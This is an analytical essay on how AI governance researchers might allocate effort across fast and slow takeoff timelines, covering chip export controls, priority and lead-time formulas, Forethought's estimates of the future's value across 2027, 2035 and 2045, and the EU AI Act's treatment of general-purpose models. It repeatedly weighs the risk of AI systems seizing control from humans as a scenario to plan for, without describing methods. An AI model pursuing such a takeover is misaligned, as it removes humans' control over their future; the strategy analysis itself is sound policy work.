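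Relaxing the controls hasn't restored the old market. The Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese companies, but Brookings reports that Beijing objected and that none of them had bought any by mid-May 2026. Small shipments have since begun, and they brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian news report. In the same report, Huawei's Eric Xu claims that his company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, although Huawei admits that figures for Nvidia's share are hard to collect.

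An earlier study, CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, gives reasons to doubt that the controls caused most of this growth. China had already set targets in 2015 for replacing foreign chipmaking equipment, and research spending at its equipment companies grew very fast before and after the US acted. China also came to dominate solar cell production without export controls to spur it on.

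Fear of controls did have an effect, however. In 2019, when no significant US controls applied to it, the memory-chip maker YMTC began removing American technology, with more than 800 people working on the effort full-time. A government may therefore start to face the long-run drawbacks of controls as soon as the other side expects them.

Other evidence suggests that the controls are achieving their short-run purpose. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire compares the product plans that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025. The best US chips were then about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and he expects them to be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Even on generous assumptions about Huawei's production, the total computing power of the chips it makes would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

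Huawei was still short of production capacity in September 2026. That month, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reported that the company had raised the price of one chip by 60%. Leading Chinese laboratories still relied largely on Nvidia chips to train their models. They can rent some of this computing power abroad, which weakens US export controls. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. New US rules in November aimed to restrict this access.

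These findings are compatible because a Chinese supplier can gain a larger share of a market that remains badly short of chips. The evidence so far suggests that the US advantage will last until at least 2027, and that China is pushing harder for self-reliance, which could erode that advantage later. Nobody knows how much it might erode, because we can't observe what China would have built without the controls, and McGuire's estimates of total output end in 2027, eight years before 2035.

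If the damage is large, it will also be hard to reverse. Washington could lift the export controls, as it once did with encryption, but the Chinese factories would still be there. Mistaken preparations for a fast takeoff are therefore hard to undo when they cause another country to invest, contrary to the usual claim that they are easy to reverse.

### What happened to earlier plans in 2026

AI laboratories paused training in 2026, and there were public calls to slow development. Both events probably made existing emergency plans more useful, because a draft pause agreement has little use if no company would consider pausing. Drafts with practical details, such as how an outsider can confirm that a training run has stopped, probably gained the most value. Papers that only argued that a pause was conceivable are now less useful.

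A lasting slowdown would help plans that assume slow progress by giving new institutions more time to mature before transformative AI arrives. But researchers who expected legislatures and regulators to set the pace must now also plan for sudden decisions by companies.

A slowdown would also make it harder to judge the forecasters. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown, so they would remain untested if companies slowed down and 2027 passed without the predicted advances. Critics would probably count them as a failure anyway, and funders might then abandon emergency planning even if it had helped bring about the slowdown.

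Some plans lost value in 2026 for reasons unrelated to takeoff. In December 2025, after the US government announced it would allow H200 sales to China, McGuire modelled the effects of Nvidia exporting three million of the chips there in 2026. Five months later, Chinese companies had bought none. A team that had spent those months designing safeguards for three million chips would have had almost nothing to apply them to, even if it had correctly predicted when transformative AI would arrive.

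## Which scenarios deserve the most effort

A research group can't prepare equally well for every scenario, and preparing only for the likeliest one would be a mistake. Effort should follow probability multiplied by *leverage*, which is how much a given effort would achieve if a scenario came true:

priority of a scenario = probability of the scenario × leverage in that scenario

A scenario with a 10% chance deserves more attention than one with a 50% chance if the same work would achieve more than five times as much in it. People usually do the most useful work first, so additional effort on a scenario achieves less. A group therefore shouldn't necessarily put all its effort into the highest-priority scenario. If each doubling of effort adds the same amount of value, the best split is in proportion to the scenarios' priorities.

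tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, applies this reasoning to a student who is considering a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027. The degree would make her 40% more effective in each later year until 2036. If she treats her median date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, as a deadline, the choice is a tie, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the rate. But people will make important decisions about AI both before and after any such date. tlevin therefore replaces the deadline with estimates from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of when those decisions will come, and multiplies them by a guess at leverage.

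| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share of total priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without leverage, the degree scores 63 points and skipping it scores 60. With leverage, the degree scores 61 and skipping it scores 87. tlevin warns that the leverage multipliers may be totally wrong, since they are adapted from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey. But the student's choice doesn't depend on their exact size, because she should skip the degree as long as her leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times her leverage in the following eight years.

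The probabilities are uncertain too, and they change quickly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalls recording a video in early 2026 about why many experts' timelines had become longer. By the time he published it, opinion was already moving the other way (Wiblin, 2026).

### The case for favouring a fast takeoff

In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that safety researchers should generally concentrate on fast takeoffs, even though slow ones are more desirable. In a slow takeoff, they expected the danger to look imminent and public support for safety work to match or exceed support for work on climate change. People might then do hundreds of times as much safety work as before, and knowing what kind of AI they were dealing with could make that work several times more valuable. In a fast takeoff, most of this extra work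 would never happen, so each piece of early work would make up a larger share of the total and probably matter more.

Suppose, as a simple model, that each doubling of total safety work reduces the risk by the same amount. If people do 100 times as much work in a slow takeoff as in a fast one, an extra paper reduces the risk only a hundredth as much in the slow takeoff. Under these assumptions, researchers should favour work aimed at a fast takeoff even if its probability is only slightly above 1%.

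The model may fail if the problem is very hard. A commenter asked Cotton-Barratt and Ord whether their conclusion depended on how likely people were to succeed in each kind of takeoff. If nobody could make AI safe in the time a fast takeoff allows, extra work on that scenario would be wasted, and researchers should focus on scenarios where they could succeed. The reply was that this should change the conclusion only modestly, because no argument about the problem's difficulty is very robust. Assuming a wide range of possible difficulties, with each tenfold increase in the work required equally likely, leads to the simple model above.

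That is a reasonable starting point, but people with strong views about how likely catastrophe is will depart from it. Delaney notes in *What timelines to act on* that someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the remaining danger to come from unusually short timelines, and so focus on those. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may focus on longer timelines because they see them as humanity's best chance.

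Another difficulty is that the model treats early and later work as interchangeable. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (Shlegeris, 2022) argues that takeoff speed also determines who does the work. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is today, so people who already worry about it do most of the research and have to solve the problem themselves. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems show many of the same faults first, and companies assign many researchers to them. People who start early should then predict what those researchers will neglect and work on that.

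Shlegeris gives an example from technical research. He had come to think that companies would use simple versions of several proposed safety methods anyway, such as having AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. Early researchers of these methods had worked out how far the methods could go, but they hadn't found one that nobody else would have tried.

The same may be true of governance. If AI spreads slowly, employment lawyers and medical regulators will probably deal with AI in their own fields without prompting, but fewer people may work on the rights of digital beings. On a neglected topic, a slow takeoff might only double the amount of work instead of multiplying it by 100. Under the simple model, the fast takeoff would then deserve more effort only if its probability were above one third. The argument for focusing on fast scenarios is therefore strongest for topics that many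 people will work on later, and a researcher can partly avoid it by choosing a topic that is likely to stay neglected.

### Research that can change the takeoff

Cotton-Barratt and Ord limit their advice to direct technical work. They argue that people who choose a strategy shouldn't assume a fast takeoff, because their choices may affect how likely one is.

Their example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. Its workings would be hard to understand, so anyone who assumes a fast takeoff should oppose it. But AI that is hard to understand may also be worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. People who assume a fast takeoff overlook this effect. Since slow takeoffs look so much better, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that people should perhaps prefer neuromorphic AI.

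For small changes, the expected benefit of a project has three parts:

benefit = *p* × (improvement in a fast takeoff) + (1 − *p*) × (improvement in a slow takeoff) + (reduction in *p*) × (value of slow − value of fast)

Suppose a fast takeoff is worth 50 points, a slow one is worth 80, and the probability of a fast takeoff is 30%. An emergency plan that improves the outcome of a fast takeoff by 1 point raises the expected value by 0.3 points. A treaty that reduces the probability of a fast takeoff to 29% also raises it by 0.3 points. But a planner who assumes a fast takeoff is certain will credit the emergency plan with a full point and the treaty with nothing.

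Most governance research belongs with the strategic choices because it usually aims to change what governments and companies do, often including how fast they develop AI. For example, the draft pause agreement assumes that a fast takeoff is close but is meant to prevent or delay one, so its drafters need to count both effects.

Governance research that looks more like technical work, such as designing a way to check whether a rival country is keeping an agreement, can also affect takeoff. In an interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord names verification as the main obstacle to a US–China agreement on superintelligence. He points out that the US and the Soviet Union eventually verified cuts to their bomber fleets by sawing aircraft in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. A comparable method for AI chips could make an agreement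 possible, and so change the odds of a fast takeoff. Researchers can more safely assume a fast takeoff when they work on what to do once it has begun, such as which officials may act and who replaces them if they are unavailable.

Research can also make a fast takeoff more likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord worry that publicising the power of self-improving AI could encourage people to build it. In the LessWrong discussion of Ord's Forethought essay, one commenter objected similarly to the claim that work on short timelines does little harm if timelines are long, arguing that Anthropic and others use the possibility of early AI to justify moving to the forefront of the field and then pushing it forward. Another commenter doubted that the advice was relevant to employees of AI companies, because the commenter thought they had no real power to make AI go well. But the first commenter's objection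 also applies to people who fund or support those companies in the hope of reducing risk. A governance group should therefore ask whether its warnings are more likely to make officials regulate AI development or to make them race.

### Forethought's estimate of what success is worth

Leverage also depends on how valuable a success would be. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) argues that people often forget this when they compare scenarios. Preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, is less valuable if the humans who stay in control then waste the future.

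The note compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development:

- **2027.** One of today's leading US companies probably gets there first, and better software then drives a rapid takeoff. Few governments or industries outside software have adopted much AI, and no binding international agreements exist. People working on AI safety have plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it.
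- **2035.** The US probably still leads, but China has a substantial chance, especially if it can make its own chips. Today's leading companies may have lost their position. Society has had a decade to adopt AI at least as capable as that of 2026, and takeoff is probably slower.
- **2045.** The US and China are about equally likely to lead. AI has long been part of the economy. Takeoff is probably slower still, which might give people time to use large amounts of human-level AI labour to prepare.

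Forethought separates work that reduces the risk of takeover from work that improves the future if no takeover happens, such as preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. The newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives a formula. In slightly simpler notation, the benefit of the best available action in a given scenario is:

benefit = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

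P is the probability of avoiding a takeover, and K is the value of the future if people avoid one, on a scale from 0 (the value after a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). P₀ and K₀ are P and K without the action, and P₁ and K₁ are P and K with it. Forethought calls (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ the *takeover impact* and P₁ × (K₁ − K₀) the *trajectory impact*.

Two of the note's contributors, Mia and Will, each estimated four probabilities and multiplied them to compare K₀ across the scenarios. Every row below assumes no takeover and that things have gone well in the rows above it. Each cell lists Mia's estimate first.

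| Probability (Mia / Will) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly all resources | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They think their values through well and can bargain with people who disagree | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
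| **Published value of the future** | **0.21 / 0.044** | **0.27 / 0.068** | **0.14 / 0.043** |

By Mia's figures, the future is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario, and by Will's it is worth 54% more. Forethought rounds this to 30–50%. The main drawback of the 2027 scenario is the greater risk that a few people seize power, while that of the 2045 scenario is the greater influence of authoritarian governments such as China's.

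The estimate gives a break-even point for people who work on preventing takeover. If the two scenarios are equally likely, a researcher who could reduce the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on 2027 only if she could reduce it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. If she thinks 2035 is twice as likely, the threshold rises to about 2.6 to 3.1 points.

Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet the condition for 2027, because skilled people would be scarcer than money. It advises funders to focus on scenarios closer to 2035. They would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027, but could build up new organisations over several years and perhaps later pay for large numbers of AI workers. Forethought also notes that the effective altruism community, which supplies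 much of the money and staff for this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow to between two and six times their current size in eight years. But governments and other donors would probably spend more too, leaving fewer good opportunities.

Forethought tentatively recommends that people trying to improve the future in other ways focus on the 2045 scenario. Their work would be wasted if AI took over, which Forethought thinks is less likely on longer timelines. Forethought is unsure whether they could achieve more in 2045. They would understand the problems better and have more resources, but they would probably have less influence over whoever was building the AI.

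### Testing the estimate

Forethought calls its note rough, and the numbers are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, but the note gives 0.14. Correcting this makes the 2035 future worth 75% more than the 2045 one on her estimates, instead of 93% more, but doesn't change the order of the scenarios.

The comparison between 2027 and 2035 is more fragile. For both contributors, more than four fifths of the gap comes from the rows about good values and careful thinking. Mia calls her numbers in those rows illegible guesses, and Will is particularly unsure about the row on careful thinking. If we count only the rows on concentration of power and other catastrophes, the 2035 future is worth 4% more than the 2027 future on Mia's estimates and 6% more on Will's. Forethought concedes that a slightly different model, or the same exercise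 on another day, could have made the 2027 future look best.

Mia's assumption about China is also open to dispute. She puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at 50% if China gains a decisive lead over other countries, while her figure for a US lead falls from 22% in 2027 to 7% in 2045. If China's risk were the same as that of the US, with everything else unchanged, the 2035 future would be worth 44% more than the 2027 one and 60% more than the 2045 one. The assumption therefore counts against the later scenarios, but 2035 comes first with or without it.

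A researcher working on takeover would do better to treat the future as about equally valuable in 2027 and 2035 than to rely on a break-even figure of 1.3 or 1.5. Her choice then depends on the probabilities and on how much she could reduce the risk in each scenario. Forethought gives no figures for that reduction, so its different advice to researchers and funders rests on judgement rather than on the calculation. The judgement is sensible, since money takes time to turn into trained staff.

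The advice to focus on 2045 is weaker. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 70% in the 2027 scenario, even complete safety in 2045 would make the same improvement only 43% more valuable. A modest difference in what the researcher could achieve would outweigh that, and the difference may sometimes be large. Mia's estimates imply a 19% chance that a few people seize power after the US gains a decisive lead in the 2027 scenario, but only about 2% in the 2045 scenario. A lawyer trying to prevent an AI-assisted coup in Washington would therefore have much more risk to reduce on short timelines, even though Forethought classes her work as improving the trajectory. The opposite may be true of someone who can influence institutions in China.

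### Hedging against early AI, or betting on it

The probabilities matter as much as the leverage. In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that people should spread their probabilities very widely, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. His own forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He also calculates that Kokotajlo's distribution implies a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

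Ord takes hedging to mean giving scenarios where AI arrives early somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because society is least prepared for them. He wants governments to hedge more. He compares a minister who picks the most convenient credible timeline to a mayor whose town is beside a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as if it won't. Ord also worries that the field is already betting on AI arriving early, but this is harder to judge.

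The priority formula gives a rough way to tell a hedge from a bet. In the essay, Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%. If leverage is three times as high in that case as later, the figure tlevin uses for the period before 2029, early AI deserves 43% of the field's effort. It would deserve 90% only if leverage were 36 times as high. The argument that hundreds of times more safety work will be done later could support a ratio that large, but only on topics where later researchers would do much the same work. A governance group that spends nearly all its time on the next five years is making a bet unless it has good reason to think its topics meet that condition or gives early AI a much higher probability than Ord does.

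It is unclear whether the field as a whole is making this bet. tlevin isn't sure that the field's effort is far from the split in the table above, where 44% of the priority falls before 2029. Ord points out that it is hard to know everything people are working on. Settling the question would take a count of projects, which neither cites.

In his interview with Wiblin, Ord accepts that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he rejects the advice that everyone should choose projects that pay off within a year or two. He argues that some slower projects would achieve far more, even allowing for the chance that they finish too late, and that different people can prepare for different dates. He thinks people avoid such projects partly because they imagine feeling foolish if AI arrives first, though that wouldn't mean the choice was wrong when they made it. His example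 is building a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away but could be the most important project if it were ten years away.

Ord's approach still treats the arrival of transformative AI as a single deadline, and readers on LessWrong questioned whether there is one. His Forethought essay gives three examples of the threshold: AI could take over if it were misaligned, has made half of people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the rate of technological progress. One commenter thought AI might become able to take over years after the other two had happened. Another replied that AI able to do so much of the economy's work would also speed up AI research enormously, so the gap would be short, and the first commenter became less certain. If the gap is long, governance research on unemployment has to be finished years before research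 on takeover, and researchers in both areas would need to decide which threshold matters for their work before using 2038 as their median deadline.

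## Work that must start before the scenario is known

A researcher who can't tell which scenario she is in might decide to wait for better evidence. How much she loses by waiting depends on the project's *lead time*, the time between when the work starts and when it has an effect. A team that can write a briefing in a week loses almost nothing. A doctoral programme in AI law needs about ten years to get its graduates into senior posts, so a university that waits until 2032 to start one won't have graduates in those posts until about 2042.

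Tawil (2026) claims in *The AI Labor Debate* that the case for acting now doesn't depend on knowing whether AI will hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually or create new ones. This argument is more convincing for retraining schemes, which take years to build, than for emergency payments, which a government can start within weeks.

### The lead-time discount

The simplest way to allow for lead time is to multiply what a project would achieve by the chance that it isn't too late:

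discounted value = value if in time × probability of taking effect in time

In his Forethought essay, Ord allows five years for an author to plan a book, win a contract, write it, get it published and wait another year or more for readers to act on it. He thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps 80% of its value. His forecast also implies that a three-year project would keep about 90% of its value and one that pays off in 2038 would keep half.

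These discounts are smaller than people tend to assume. A five-year project has to be only 25% more valuable than the best quick one to make up for its discount. Ord told Wiblin that even a 50% loss hardly matters if the slow project would otherwise achieve 10 or 100 times as much. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

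Ord can be this relaxed because he thinks early AI is fairly unlikely. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at 35–65%. At the low end of that range, a book started in January 2027 keeps less than 65% of its expected value, and at the high end less than 35%.

The formula also assumes that work keeps its full value until the deadline and has none afterward. But a book published a month before transformative AI would have hardly any time to influence anyone, and one published a month after might still be of some use if humans are making the decisions.

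Ord says a bigger omission is that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. A commenter on Ord (2014), an earlier essay about when to work on such risks, doubted that neglect makes early work more valuable, because whoever starts first does the easy work and leaves only the hard work to others, which should cancel out the advantage.

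The commenter would be right if everyone knew the deadline, because only the total work done by then would matter. An uncertain deadline changes this. In the simple model from the discussion of leverage, the value of an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the total. Suppose there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, after the field has done 10 units of work, and an 80% chance that it arrives later, after 100 units.

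- A unit of work done now counts in both cases: 0.2/10 + 0.8/100 = 0.028.
- A unit done after the fifth year counts only if AI arrives late: 0.8/100 = 0.008.

Work done now is therefore worth 3.5 times as much, whereas the simple discount would make it worth only 1.25 times as much. A project that produces future labour, such as training researchers, has to return at least 3.5 units for each unit it uses. Some projects return far more. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. But this is a founder's account of one of his own successes, so it is better evidence that such returns are possible than that they are typical.

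### Leaving the work to later AI

Some work can wait because AI will soon do it better. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of drug discovery. If AI is about to speed it up dramatically, extra searching by hand now makes a difference only until then. But they disagree with people who would leave everything except AI safety to a safe superintelligence, and they describe four situations in which preparation can't be left to later systems.

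Work must start early when a problem could arise before AI is capable enough to help solve it. For example, a small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a government, and the group would then control any better AI built afterwards. Work must also start early when the opportunity to influence a decision may soon pass. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to reach major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant agreement has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged.

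Preparation also can't wait if it takes a long time and AI wouldn't speed it up much. Countries take years to negotiate treaties, officials and chief executives serve terms of several years, and people who must make decisions during an intelligence explosion may not have time to learn the background once it starts.

Finally, some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power. Suppose the US has an 80% chance of reaching superintelligence first and China has a 20% chance, and the winner could take everything. If each country values resources by their square root (so that the first tenth matters more than the last), a guaranteed fifth is worth 0.45 to China, compared with 0.2 for the gamble. A guaranteed four fifths is worth 0.89 to the US, compared with 0.8, so both should agree in advance to split the resources this way. Once the US has won, however, sharing would reduce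 its payoff from 1 to 0.89, and it would have no selfish reason to agree.

The tests give different answers for three possible projects:

| | US–China pact to share the gains | Doctoral programme in AI law | Licensing rules for nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the problem come before AI can help? | Yes, the race comes first | Partly | Probably not |
| Does the opportunity close early? | Yes | No | Probably not |
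| Is the lead time long? | Yes, years of negotiation | Yes, about ten years | Not for a first draft |
| Does agreement require ignorance of who will hold power? | Yes | No | Mostly no |
| Can it wait? | No | No, if it is worth doing at all | Yes |

The case for starting early is strongest for the pact, but the pact is useless if the winner can ignore it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very hard, so a research team should start with that problem. Part of it is verifying compliance, and good ideas for that may take years. Ord complained to Wiblin that many people who dismiss verification have thought about it for less than eight hours.

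The doctoral programme can't be left until later because it takes so long to train people, but for the same reason its graduates may come too late to be useful. On Ord's forecast, the chance that they reach senior posts before transformative AI is only slightly better than even. A university that expects transformative AI before 2030 should drop the programme and teach short courses to people who are already officials.

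MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology to arrive late in the explosion of new technology, when powerful AI could help write the rules. They would still like a few people to build expertise in it, because nanotechnology could affect other problems.

Work can also be urgent because it lets people get help from AI sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. Changing procurement rules takes time, and getting AI advice even a few months earlier could be very valuable during an intelligence explosion.

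The tests suggest a yes-or-no answer, but nobody can be sure what later AI will do. A 2026 forum post, *Which questions can't we punt*, argues that AI could make today's extra strategy research orders of magnitude less valuable unless it helps before then or improves the help that AI gives. It therefore recommends concentrating on decisions that people will have to make early in the transition. Ord replied that uncertainty makes this advice much weaker. Let *q* be the chance that AI later does 100 times as much work on a topic, leaving today's contribution worth a hundredth as much:

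share of value kept = (1 − *q*) + *q*/100

At *q* = 50%, the work keeps about half its value, and at 90% it keeps about 11%. Ord concludes that researchers should weigh this when choosing a topic but shouldn't rule any topic out because of it, since a researcher's best topic is often more than twice as good as her second best. If returns diminish as in the example above, a topic with a 50% chance of being taken over by AI should still get about half as much work as an equally important one with no such chance.

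Ord doubts that *q* often exceeds 90%. The company with the best AI might not use it on the topic, and outside researchers might not have access to it. AI might become good at engineering well before it becomes good at conceptual questions. Politicians may also need years to get used to an idea, so the analysis has to come early. Ord acknowledges that his model is all-or-nothing, but a smaller contribution from AI would strengthen his case. If AI did only 10 times as much work, the 11% would become 19%.

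He also suggests doing such projects as if the AI help will never come. For example, a paper on nanotechnology should be usable by officials who have no AI advice, because those with excellent AI advice probably won't need the paper.

### Paying to keep a choice open

A government can take a cheap first step toward a new institution now, which would let it build the full institution faster if it later decides to. The benefit of being able to decide after learning more is called *option value*.

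Suppose an agency to inspect data centres would cost 10 points. It would prevent 30 points of harm in an early intelligence explosion, which has a 20% chance of happening, and would achieve nothing otherwise.

- Building it now is worth 0.2 × 30 − 10 = −4.
- Waiting for clear evidence is worth 0, because passing the law and hiring the staff would take two years, and by then it would be too late.
- Drafting the statute and training a small team for 1 point, so that the agency could open within three months of a warning, is worth 0.2 × (30 − 10) − 1 = 3.

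The first step is useful only if it shortens the lead time and somebody acts on the warning. If the government would use the preparations only a quarter of the time, the expected benefit falls from 4 points to 1, which only covers the cost. The preparations also need upkeep, since trained people leave and drafts go out of date. If maintenance cost another point a year, the preparations would cost more than they were worth after about three years without a warning.

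Agreements can also be conditional. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest limits on claiming resources in space that would apply only if an intelligence explosion began or the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's economy. Countries may accept such a limit more easily before it restricts them. They would need to agree beforehand on what counts as an intelligence explosion, which MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest could be defined as the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers.

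### Preparing for the wrong kind of AI

The drafted statute might turn out to regulate the wrong thing. Ord called this problem nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe, then finds that another part of AI was more critical, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later.

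If that were true of the statute, the option's benefit would fall from 4 points to 0.4, well below its cost. The trained team would lose less of its value, because people who know how to inspect a data centre and write regulations can learn about a new kind of AI. Ord made the same point about general-purpose resources such as money, advocates and political influence, which people can use for whatever turns out to matter.

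Ord also gave four reasons to do some work early. Correcting a field's direction and improving people's skills both help more the sooner they happen. Early work can attract more workers, and Ord thought an hour spent building a movement might well produce a hundred hours of later work. But growing too fast could change the movement's values or make it collapse. Lastly, some research has stages that people must finish in order. Ord was least sure of this reason, since the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. He concluded that people should concentrate on direction, skills and growth first and leave most research on specific risks until later.

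That advice applies less well now. In 2014, Ord relied on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. His own median for transformative AI, a somewhat different threshold, is now 2038. The date has hardly moved, but it is 12 years away instead of 26, and researchers can study systems that didn't exist in 2014. Nearsightedness is still a good reason to avoid detailed rules for 2040, and some governance research from before large language models did prove misdirected. But it doesn't justify waiting when preparing for an intelligence explosion in 2027.

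In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that uncertainty about the deadline favoured more direct research. He compared an extra unit of safety work aimed at AI arriving by 2035 with one aimed at AI arriving between 2035 and 2085. His inputs were median estimates from a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

His first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later:

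0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, people could see what it required 1.5 times as well, and late AI would receive 10 times as much work in total. Work aimed at early AI therefore came out about three times as valuable. The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase in the total so far remains a 1% increase later. What matters then is how much work people have already done on each problem, and the answer reverses:

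0.22 × 3 = 0.66

The estimates are very rough. In the first model, multiplying the lowest answers Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave for each input produces 0.12, and multiplying the highest produces 153. He concluded only that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that work for late AI should aim mainly to attract other people. His probabilities are also out of date. With his other inputs unchanged, work for early AI comes out ahead in the second model once early AI is more than a third as likely as late AI, and Ord's current forecast probably puts it above that threshold.

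The same disagreement arises over money, the most flexible resource. Earlier models of philanthropy favoured investing now and spending later. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argued in 2022 that donors concerned about AGI should probably already be spending more. Saved money is useful only if there is still time to train people and finish the work it funds.

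Specific research and field-building also depend on each other. Another commenter on Ord's 2014 essay argued that a movement needs actual research to form around, and that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it. Ord accepted that a field needs some early research to give it credibility and direction. The doctoral programme in AI law, for instance, will need draft statutes for its students to critique, including some written for a kind of AI that is never built.

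## Governance research overtaken by large language models, 2019 to 2023

People have already written rules for one kind of AI, only for the market to move to another. In the late 2010s most commercial AI systems did one job, such as scoring loan applications or recognising faces. By 2023 a single *large language model*, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, could draft contracts, write software and tutor schoolchildren. Governance research from before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is therefore a test of what stays useful when researchers have the wrong picture of AI.

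Seven pieces of work from 2018 to 2021 suit the test, because each depended on a recognisable premise about AI and left enough of a record to show what became of it. They are the European Commission's draft AI Act, OpenAI's staged release of its GPT-2 model, Allan Dafoe's research agenda, Eric Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services", the Windfall Clause, research on chip supply chains at Georgetown University, and a list of research ideas by Markus Anderljung and Alexis Carlier. All seven are well known, and leaving out forgotten work probably makes early research look more durable than it was.

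### A law built on intended purpose

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted specific uses of AI into four levels of risk. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. Hiring tools were high-risk, so their providers would have to meet standards for data quality and pass an assessment before selling them. Chatbot providers would only have to disclose that users were talking to a machine, and providers of spam filters would have no new duties.

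The EU regulates toys and lifts through product-safety law. Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* explains that this kind of law works when a product has a single purpose, because someone can assess the risks of that use. The draft Act based an AI system's risk level on the purpose its provider intended.

Suppose a recruitment firm pays for access to a general language model and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The model's developer didn't design it for hiring, so the high-risk duties fall on the firm, which can't inspect the training data or make the developer fix the model. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, raised this problem in an opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group. The US government later made the opposite complaint, that developers can't manage the risks of uses they can't see. *AI Act and Open Source*, a history of the provisions by Open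 Future, a think tank that favours open-source AI, quotes both. Both objections were sound, because one company controlled the model and another knew what it was for.

The Commission could have anticipated this. In June 2020, ten months before the proposal, OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3 and stressed in its announcement that customers could try the model on almost any task in English. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, recalls that his organisation and others pointed out the gap in a public consultation in August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT was released.

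### How the Council and Parliament changed the text

The Commission's proposal could become law only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed on a text. Each adopted its own version before negotiating. The Council's presidency rotates every six months, so three governments in turn rewrote its version.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
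|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No separate rules |
| November 2021 | Council, Slovenian presidency | No intended purpose, so no duties |
| May 2022 | Council, French presidency | Some high-risk duties for developers if others might put the system to a high-risk use |
| December 2022 | Council's agreed position, Czech presidency | Some high-risk duties, but the Commission decides later how they apply |
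| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for developers of all "foundation models" |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Basic duties for all general-purpose models, stricter ones for the most powerful |

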